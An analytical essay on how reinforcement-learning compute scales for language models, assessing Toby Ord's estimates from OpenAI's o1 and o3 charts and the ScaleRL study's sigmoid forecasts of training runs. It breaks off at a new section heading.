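Developers have published very little about how much extra RL compute improves a model. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to work this out from a few charts that OpenAI had released. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to improve a model as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute does, and a million-fold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. The first estimate follows fairly directly from the charts, but the second needs several further assumptions, some of them weak.

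### Two slopes on the o1 chart

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span roughly a 100-fold increase. The points on both graphs lie close to a straight line. Ord read accuracy as rising from about 33% to 66% with RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with inference compute.

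The readings give gains of about 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute and 30 per tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord treats the RL line as half as steep, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute (two tenfold increases) takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute (four).

The rounded readings imply a ratio of 0.55. At 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% would take 4,300 times as much compute. But Ord assumes that the plotted points lie on the middle of an S-shaped curve. A logistic curve, the standard S-shape, drawn through the same two readings gives 11,000 times as much.

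The chart from the o3 launch covers a wider range of compute and uses a different version of AIME. It shows o1's training over a 1,000-fold increase in compute and o3's over a further tenfold increase. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% across the full range.

| Chart | Reading | RL increase needed to go from 20% to 80%, straight line | Same, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase | 4,300-fold | 11,000-fold |
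| o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase | 7,400-fold | 4,500-fold |

So 10,000 is a reasonable round estimate, though slightly high. Small misreadings of the chart can change it a lot, because an error in the slope changes the exponent. The straight-line answer would be 28,000 if accuracy on the o1 chart really rose by 27 points, and 1,200 if it rose by 39.

Ord also compared how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. If a tenfold increase in RL is worth about a threefold increase in inference, then o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, should match o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's graph shows roughly that. GPT-5 also matched o3's scores on SWE-bench (software) and GPQA Diamond (science) with about a third of the tokens. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI never disclosed that figure, so this comparison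 is not really a test of the rule. In both comparisons, the newer model may have needed fewer tokens partly because of better data or algorithms.

The inference slope has broader support than the RL slope. Ord found about the same rise, from 20% to 80% over a 100-fold increase in inference compute, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another set of AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Some other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different, often shallower, slope. For RL, all the training curves come from one developer's models on one kind of mathematics test. Ord argues that no rival can be scaling RL much better, since rivals' models are about as good as OpenAI's. That is weak evidence, because similar scores don't show how much compute each developer used.

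### From 10,000-fold to a million-fold

The million-fold estimate compares RL with pretraining, which the o1 chart does not cover. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord takes from two earlier studies that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. That is three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many as inference, which makes six, or a million. As a formula:

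RL increase = 100^(e × r)

Here e is how many factors of ten of inference compute replace one factor of ten of training compute, and r is how many factors of ten of RL compute replace one of inference compute. Ord uses e = 1.5 and r = 2.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on AIME per tenfold increase in inference | 30 points | Read off OpenAI's chart |
| Gain on AIME per tenfold increase in RL | 15 to 17 points | Read off two OpenAI charts |
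| Factors of ten of RL per factor of ten of inference (r) | 2 | Calculated from the two slopes |
| Pretraining increase per GPT generation | 100-fold | Rough historical figure |
| Factors of ten of inference per factor of ten of training (e) | 1.5 | Borrowed from two studies |
| The slopes hold over six factors of ten of RL | – | Assumed; the charts cover four |
| Slopes on AIME apply to general capability | – | Assumed |

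In one of the two borrowed studies, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained the game-playing system AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Training compute and inference compute traded off by a simple rule. Jones was surprised by how easily inference replaced training, and suggested that inference has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the system for all of them.

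AlphaZero learns by RL from games against itself, so the training compute in this study is RL compute, but Ord uses the result as a stand-in for pretraining. Taken at face value, the result would mean that ten times more RL compute improves performance more than ten times more inference compute, the opposite of what the o1 chart shows. AlphaZero's search gives it something to learn from at every move, which a pass-or-fail reward does not, so the result may not carry over to language models, but that is equally a reason not to use it for pretraining.

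The other study, Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), covers several techniques. They repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute changes with skill. Weak players needed slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace one of training compute. For strong players the rate nearly reversed, with 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute replacing 1.6 of training compute.

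For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that one to two factors of ten of inference compute could replace about one factor of ten of training compute on most tasks. On tasks that involve sequential reasoning, they expected two to three factors of ten of inference to replace about two of training. Ord's ratio of 1.5 is the top of the range for sequential tasks (three divided by two). His earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites the same two studies for a range of one to two. With r = 2, that range puts the RL increase anywhere from 10,000-fold to 100 million-fold. Villalobos and Atkinson had no figure for chain-of-thought reasoning, the technique that matters most here, because their report came out more than a year before o1.

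More recent data give a similar exchange rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best ones in each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 1e24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2. With r = 2, a gap of 1.4 gives an RL increase of about 400,000-fold, and a gap of 1.2 gives about 40,000-fold. The models also differ in age and training method, so training compute is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

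The same analysis found that the value of extra inference depends heavily on the task. It compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on the science coding benchmark SciCode, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. If the inference slope varies this much, r probably does too, and a single value measured on AIME is a poor basis for forecasting general capability.

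Ord illustrated a million-fold increase using Grok 4's run on 200,000 GPUs. Scaling that run up by a million would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that RL could not deliver even one more gain of that size, and that cheap RL scaling would end after about one more tenfold increase. The revised version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for a tenfold or 100-fold increase. In a later online exchange, Ord put the required increase at 100,000-fold rather than a million-fold, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

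### Why the slope might not be fixed

Ord linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information in each RL reward. Critics pointed out that this can't explain a slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, its line on a logarithmic graph would sit further to the right but rise just as steeply. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit the slope.

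Longer rollouts could make RL less efficient. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the average response grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. A developer could get a steeper slope by keeping rollouts short, but would lose some of the benefit of longer reasoning. One critic guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten in compute as pretraining does for the same gain, compared with Ord's figure of three. On that guess, a gain like one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

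A more basic objection is that RL and inference are not substitutes. Extra inference helps a given model only up to some level, and RL raises that level. If the 10,000-fold rule held everywhere, the pretrained version of Grok 4 should match the finished model when given 100 times as many tokens, which seems very unlikely. Ord replied that he does not dispute this and that most of the benefit of RL comes from making longer reasoning useful. He had compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it probably came from. On AIME-style problems, RL added 4 percentage points at the same response length, and the longer reasoning it made possible added another 45. On GPQA Diamond, the two gains were closer, at 9 and 15 points.

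Ord's main concern is that customers pay for longer reasoning every time they use a model, while a developer pays for training once. Critics answered that customers will pay more for a model that can do longer tasks because it is worth more to them. Ord accepts this for some business uses but doubts it for consumers. Someone who now pays about $1 a day might pay $10, but most people could not pay $1,000. He also said that his closing remark, about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, came across more strongly than he intended.

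### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI agreed that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve. It had two main doubts about the rest of the argument, the first of which was the quality of the data. The o1 chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and outsiders don't know the details that scaling trends often depend on. The missing numbers are the lesser problem, because estimating a slope requires only relative compute. The revised version of Ord's essay reproduces a later copy of the chart with relative numbers, which confirm that each axis covers about a 100-fold increase.

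The more serious problem with the slope is that better training recipes can change it. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though with far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently in 2024, when it was a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably improved the slope since then, largely with better and more varied tasks. If they doubled it and the inference slope stayed the same, a 100-fold increase in RL compute would raise benchmark scores as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

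Epoch AI's second doubt was about how long inference would stay more expensive. On the benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the top of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

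Estimates of this trend vary enormously. Ruiloba Portilla found a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks, but the average was 27-fold or 32,000-fold depending on whether it included the lowest score threshold. The fall seems to have continued. According to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's November 2026 models, most of OpenAI's graphs show these models reaching a given score at a much lower price than Anthropic's models. OpenAI chose those graphs, so they probably overstate its advantage.

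Falling costs weaken Ord's conclusion about customers but do not change his slopes. The fall in costs may also slow. Epoch AI notes that part of it comes from small models trained to imitate larger ones, and that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Ord had allowed for some efficiency gains, assuming that efficiency would improve about threefold a year and that developers would use the savings to run longer reasoning at a constant price.

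### Pretraining after GPT-5

Ord's argument also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which would leave RL and inference as the main ways to use more compute. This was a common view in October 2025, after GPT-5 appeared to have used less compute than GPT-4.5. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Epoch AI's researchers expected the old trend to resume with GPT-6. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by one estimate, and a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them.

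In November 2026 OpenAI published data that help settle this. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models on its internal code. Log-perplexity is the same as pretraining loss, so lower is better. Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, describes the test data as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training.

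GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although the much larger GPT-4.5 did better. The loss fell quickly starting with GPT-5.3. It is now below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving major open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 40% at 0.91 to 47% at 0.76.

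So Ord was largely right about the period he described but wrong to expect the trend to continue. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but it does not separate the two, so the data don't show how much came from compute alone.

If pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, most of the large improvement in OpenAI's models over that period must have come from RL, other post-training and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress across benchmarks accelerated at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. This acceleration fits Ord's view that RL had so far been worth scaling because it started from so little compute, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from RL itself and how much from longer reasoning.

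Since GPT-5.3, returns to RL have become harder to measure by comparing released models. Any gain now includes an improvement in pretraining, so a line through the scores of successive models would overstate the returns to RL. Log-perplexity can't isolate RL's contribution either because, as OpenAI points out, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's capabilities without lowering its log-perplexity.

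Ord has asked whether the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI switched at GPT-4o to a tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) with a larger vocabulary, which the chart may not correct for. Larger vocabularies tend to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could therefore be missing from the chart, but a single switch at GPT-4o would not explain the fall after GPT-5.2.

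Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokeniser. It scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This suggests that low scores are not specific to OpenAI's models, but it provides little evidence about the flat part of the curve.

### Inference beyond the training range

The inference slope may not hold beyond the amount of inference a model used per task in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes scaling up to that amount from scaling past it. If rollouts during RL were at most 100,000 tokens long, some models would stop improving at 100,000 tokens, while others would still be improving at a million, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were of the first kind, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps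 only in some domains.

A few very long rollouts should not define the training range, so Tillman sets its upper limit, N, at the level of compute per task that covers 99% of training compute. Two numbers describe performance beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts another 20 points and the model gains 10, the slope is 0.5.

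If o1 was of the first kind, its inference line covers only the range that RL had already covered. OpenAI could not have extended the line another 100-fold just by letting the model think longer. It would first have had to train on much longer rollouts, which takes more RL compute. RL and inference compute would therefore have to grow together, and it would make little sense to ask which gives the better return.

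The comparison is more favourable to RL if the model extrapolates well to rollouts longer than those it was trained on. A developer could then train on fairly short rollouts and let customers pay for much longer ones, so a given amount of RL compute would make more inference useful. Outsiders can't tell from published charts which case applies, because they don't know how much compute a model used per task in training.

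### What a slope can support

The charts are good enough for a modest forecast. For a model similar to o1 or o3, ten times as much RL compute should add about 15 points on a mathematics test where the model scores near the middle of the range. Equivalently, the model should reach its old score with about a third of the tokens. Applying this estimate to a 2026 model assumes that the recipe has not improved since 2024, so the true gain could well be larger.

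The table below repeats the million-fold calculation with other exchange rates between inference and training, and for the case where better recipes have made the RL curve as steep as the inference curve. The years assume that RL compute grows fourfold a year, which developers may not be able to keep up for long.

| Factors of ten of inference per factor of ten of training (e) | RL increase for one GPT generation, r = 2 | Years | RL increase, r = 1 | Years |
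|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000-fold | 7 | 100-fold | 3 |
| 1.4 | 400,000-fold | 9 | 630-fold | 5 |
| 1.5 (Ord's value) | 1 million-fold | 10 | 1,000-fold | 5 |
| 2 | 100 million-fold | 13 | 10,000-fold | 7 |

The answers range from 100-fold to 100 million-fold, so the million-fold figure should not be an input to a forecast. Ord's practical conclusion is more robust than that figure. Even the most favourable case takes about three years of fourfold annual growth, and RL is no longer a small part of the training budget. However, the whole table depends on r, which can't be determined by comparing released models. Measuring r requires experiments that vary RL compute and keep the base model, tasks and algorithm the same.

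## Predicting the rest of a training run from its early part

In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues published the first large set of experiments on whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and presented the results at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The early part of a stable run does predict the rest, at least when the run continues for two to three times as long. But their curves level off much sooner than the ones OpenAI published for o1 and o3, so the curves may be a poor guide to what a developer gains from a much larger scale-up.

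### The experiment and the curve

Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of worked reasoning, so it could already reason at some length when RL began. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times, and the average pass rate over the 16,000 attempts is one point on the curve.

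Once a run has used all the training problems, it repeats them, so more compute means more passes over the same problems. The first pass took about 1,500 GPU-hours in most runs. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero but on faster chips.

The curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid/C)ᴮ)

- R(C) is the pass rate on the held-out problems after C GPU-hours of RL.
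- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A.
- B sets the steepness. The larger it is, the narrower the range of compute over which the model makes most of its gain.

The table shows an invented example with B = 2, a starting pass rate of 0.30, a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours.

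| GPU-hours | Multiple of Cmid | Share of the gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.30 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 80% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 94% | 0.58 |
| 25,000 | 10 | 99% | 0.60 |

Almost all of the gain occurs within two orders of magnitude of compute. A smaller B spreads the gain over a wider range of compute. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 9 times as much compute if B is 2, and 81 times as much if B is 1.

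Pretraining researchers normally use a power law, which for a pass rate would be R = A − D/Cᴮ, with D a constant. This falls without limit as C approaches zero, but a pass rate can't go below 0, so the power law can describe only the later part of a run. Discarding the early part is a problem in RL because even the longest run has only about 75 points. At high compute, where C is much larger than Cmid, the sigmoid is approximately a power law, A − (A − R₀)·Cmidᴮ/Cᴮ.

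Khatri and colleagues compared power-law and sigmoid fits on the first half of their longest run. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 hours instead. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. The fitting program only searched for sigmoids with ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, but 0.645 is well inside that range, so the restriction probably made little difference.

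### How hard the forecasts were

The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and then letting the run continue. The first three columns below describe three of these tests. The remaining columns are calculated from the published values of A, B and Cmid.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked at | Share of gain at end of fit | Share at check | Largest possible rise in between |
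|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, batch of 768 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% | 4 points |
| 8 billion parameters, batch of 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% | 3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% | 6 points |

The longer runs followed the fitted curves closely. Forecasts also stayed accurate when the researchers allowed longer rollouts or trained on mathematics and code together. To see how much chance affects a run, they did the first run in the table three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

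These forecasts were easier than they sound because each model had already made about 90% or more of its gain by the end of the fitted part. In the 100,000-hour run, the curve rises by at most 3 points over the second half, even if the model started from a pass rate of zero. A forecast of no further improvement would have been almost as accurate as the sigmoid. The test helped rule out the power law's ceiling of 1.0, but it provides little evidence about forecasting a run from its first few per cent.

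An earlier fit would be much less reliable, because early data cannot determine the ceiling and the midpoint separately. Well below Cmid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)·(C/Cmid)ᴮ, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can produce almost the same curve. If B is 2, doubling the total gain and moving the midpoint 41% later changes the score at 0.3 of the original Cmid by less than 0.5% of the original total gain. The two curves separate clearly only around the original Cmid, where they differ by 17% of that gain.

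Shen and colleagues had enough data to fit the sigmoid for only one size of chess model, 20 million parameters, and concluded that a ceiling is not reliable unless the run is long enough to reach it. The fits are steadier when the data already cover most of the curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same formula to the share of problems a system had solved so far, and removing the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. It still recommends using the fits to supplement long runs, not replace them.

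The formula also cannot describe a run that gets worse. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Khatri and colleagues found that runs usually broke down once that share reached 10–15%. In their own recipe it stayed below 5% for most of training, so a forecaster with access to the training logs would have some warning if it started to rise.

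### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then removed one choice at a time from the recipe in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

In the short runs, numerical precision made one of the largest differences. The generator and the trainer run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the algorithm depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

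The type of loss also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, stops learning from a token once the token's probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it, and had a much higher ceiling. DAPO's fitted ceiling was also very sensitive to its upper limit, falling from 0.530 with the limit at 0.26 to 0.480 at 0.27. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the limit changes the ceiling itself, but it seems more likely that fits to short, unstable runs vary by much more than the 0.02 measured on the finished recipe.

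The finished recipe gave the following fits. The last column is calculated from the other values.

| Run | Ceiling A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, batch of 768) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 | 10,000 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
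| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 16,000 |
| Mathematics and code: mathematics score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 8,500 |
| Mathematics and code: code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 13,000 |

Larger batches and longer rollouts each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed four to five times as much compute to get close to it. These runs looked worse than the standard one early in training, so a developer who chose after a short trial, without fitting a curve, would have picked the wrong settings for a long run. The larger model was better in both respects, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

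Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and rollouts and how to normalise advantages, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Changing the number of rollouts per prompt at a fixed batch size made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

The paper's abstract lists the method of overlapping generation and training among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that move the ceiling. When the researchers removed single components from the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin every time, even without the 32-bit fix or with DAPO's loss in place of CISPO. The effect of a design choice on the ceiling can therefore depend on the rest of the recipe and on the model. The 32-bit fix greatly improved a weak recipe, made little difference to a good one on the small model, and helped again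 on Scout.

### Prompts that stop teaching the model

Two of ScaleRL's components deal with prompts on which every rollout gets the same score. By default, these prompts still count towards the batch when the algorithm averages the loss, which weakens the update from the other prompts. ScaleRL leaves them out of the average. This raised the ceiling in the short runs, but it doesn't reduce the amount of generation, because the model has already generated the rollouts. DAPO's original method also samples new prompts until the batch is full.

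The other component does save generation, by permanently dropping any problem that the model has solved in at least 90% of its attempts. ScaleRL does this because problems that have become easy tend to stay easy.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's first reasoning model, describes a stricter filter. The model first makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the system continues only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. The model then makes another 112 attempts, and the system keeps the full group of 128 if the overall pass rate is between 10% and 80%. Rejecting a problem at the first stage saves those 112 attempts.

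As a model improves, fewer problems pass filters like these. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had received more than 20,000 H100-hours of RL and stopped improving. Only about 25% of its 136,000 training problems still produced a mixture of successes and failures. The researchers made new problems by removing key steps from textbook passages and other solutions and asking the model to choose the missing text from a list. Over another 1,100 GPU-hours, the model's score on science and engineering questions rose by 3.48 points with the new problems added, compared with 0.13 on the old ones alone. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving after 300 steps on the old data, and also started improving again with the new problems.

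The plateau in those runs came from the data, so a sigmoid fitted to the scores would have given a ceiling that new problems could raise. Something similar may apply to ScaleRL, which made repeated passes over one dataset. The training schedule can also produce a plateau. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traced one to a learning rate that fell towards zero. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, accuracy measured without regard to formatting rose from 30% to 41%. Khatri and colleagues used a constant rate, so a falling learning rate does not explain their ceilings.

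### Tests on other runs

ScaleRL's main results come from one mathematics dataset, which supplied both the training and the held-out problems. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) points out that the study doesn't show how different data would change the curves or which base model to choose. The article describes RL curves as most useful for comparing algorithms on a given model. The survey *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) calls the formula "a reading device rather than a universal law".

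Scores on outside benchmarks don't always follow the held-out curve. In ScaleRL's small-batch runs, they stopped rising early while the held-out pass rate kept improving. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on outside benchmarks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in one run and on mathematics and code in another. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

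The straight line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics benchmarks and the average score, but less reliable for coding and planning.

The fitted ceilings were much less stable than the forecasts. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the mixed run's ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps, even though the scores were the same. The model had already reached 36.7%, so its predicted remaining gain was about 12 points with the first measure and about one with the second. The mathematics run's ceiling on this benchmark was the maximum of 100%, although the model had reached only 35%. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values do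 not establish long-run ceilings.

A much broader test suggests that ScaleRL's runs were unusually predictable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 public training runs, including 150 RL runs, and used various methods to predict each run from its first 20%. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced the error relative to a baseline that repeats the last observed value. On pretraining and fine-tuning losses, the best curve-fitting method cut the error by 62%, but on RL reward curves it cut the error by only 13%.

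The best language model cut the error on those curves by 43%. About a third of its advantage over curve fitting came from reading the experiment's description and code, so these contain useful information that the curve alone does not. No method reliably recognised runs that would fail.

ScaleRL tested prediction under more favourable conditions than the other study. Khatri and colleagues fitted between a third and a half of each run, averaged every point over 16,000 rollouts, and had chosen their recipe partly for its stability. Zhao and colleagues used rewards that other people had logged, many of them noisy. A developer with a mature recipe is probably closer to the position of Khatri and colleagues, and an outsider reading someone else's training log to that of Zhao and colleagues.

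Researchers can also extrapolate the model itself instead of its score. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the values that two checkpoints assign to each possible next token and extends the change between them in a straight line. Across four benchmarks, the extrapolated model averaged 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for a model that was actually trained. The method takes little compute to improve a model, but as a forecast it overestimated the real run's score.

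None of these tests supports extrapolating a hundredfold. The closest evidence comes from pretraining. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted a sigmoid to an open model's accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common sense. The curve matched the first 80,000 steps to within about 2 points, but it was 11 points too high at 18 times the compute.

### One run and a series of scale-ups

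OpenAI's combined o1 and o3 chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A sigmoid through those two points with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% has a B of about 0.33. If B were 2 instead, the same rise would take less than a fivefold increase in compute. A floor of 20% and a ceiling of 90% would raise B only to about 0.64, far below the 1.65 to 2.44 that ScaleRL's runs gave for mathematics.

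The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of curve measure different things. ScaleRL's formula applies to one model trained on one dataset with fixed settings. A developer that increases compute over several models can also write new tasks, allow longer rollouts and improve the algorithm, and each of these changes may raise the ceiling.

A series of such curves can look like a straight line even though each run levels off quickly. In the invented example in the next table, every model starts at 15% and has a B of 2. Each new set-up has a ceiling 15 points higher than the last and needs ten times as much compute to reach its midpoint.

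| Set-up | Ceiling | Cmid | Compute used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 4 | 29% |
| 2 | 45% | 10 | 40 | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 100 | 400 | 57% |
| 4 | 75% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 71% |

The score rises by about 14 points for every tenfold increase in compute, close to the slope of OpenAI's chart. But if the developer had kept the first set-up and used 1,000 times as much compute, the score would have risen by only one point.

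ScaleRL's results suggest that longer rollouts and larger batches could explain only part of such a rise. Each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points with four to five times as much compute, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI's slope was about three times as steep, though on a different test. Model size had a larger effect in ScaleRL, but o1 and o3 reportedly had the same base model. If changes in the training setup explain OpenAI's chart, most of the improvement must have come from better tasks and algorithms.

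Microsoft AI reports a climb of this kind, with log-linear improvement over thousands of RL steps, but it changed the set-up repeatedly. It raised the maximum rollout length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in five stages. It also switched to newer base models, fine-tuning each one on about a million successful rollouts from the previous stage before resuming RL. The pass-rate filter kept changing which problems the model trained on. Microsoft AI did not run a comparison with everything held fixed, so the report shows that a long climb can come from many changes of set-up, but not that it needs them.

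The axis also matters here, because longer rollouts make later steps use more compute, and the slope is then shallower against compute than against steps. The same applies to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which reports log-linear growth with RL steps in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, along with smooth gains on held-out tasks. Meta does not say whether it changed the tasks or settings during training. If it kept both fixed, the result would be harder to reconcile with ScaleRL, unless the chart covers only the nearly straight middle of a sigmoid.

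Other differences could make OpenAI's curve shallower even within a single run. ScaleRL began with a model already trained on worked reasoning, so RL may have had less room to improve it. A broad set of tasks may also produce a more gradual curve than a narrow one. If the model learns easy tasks early and hard ones much later, its average score rises slowly even when its score on each task rises steeply. OpenAI has published too little about its training to show how much either difference contributed.

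Which curve a forecaster should use depends on how the developer plans to use the extra compute. If the developer will only continue an existing run, the sigmoid is the better guide, and a run well past its midpoint has little left to gain. If the developer is planning a new model with new tasks and ten times as much RL compute, the old run's ceiling does not limit the new one. The forecast then depends mostly on how much the new set-up raises the ceiling, and the early part of the old run contains almost no information about that.

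## Predicting across model sizes, sampling choices and tasks

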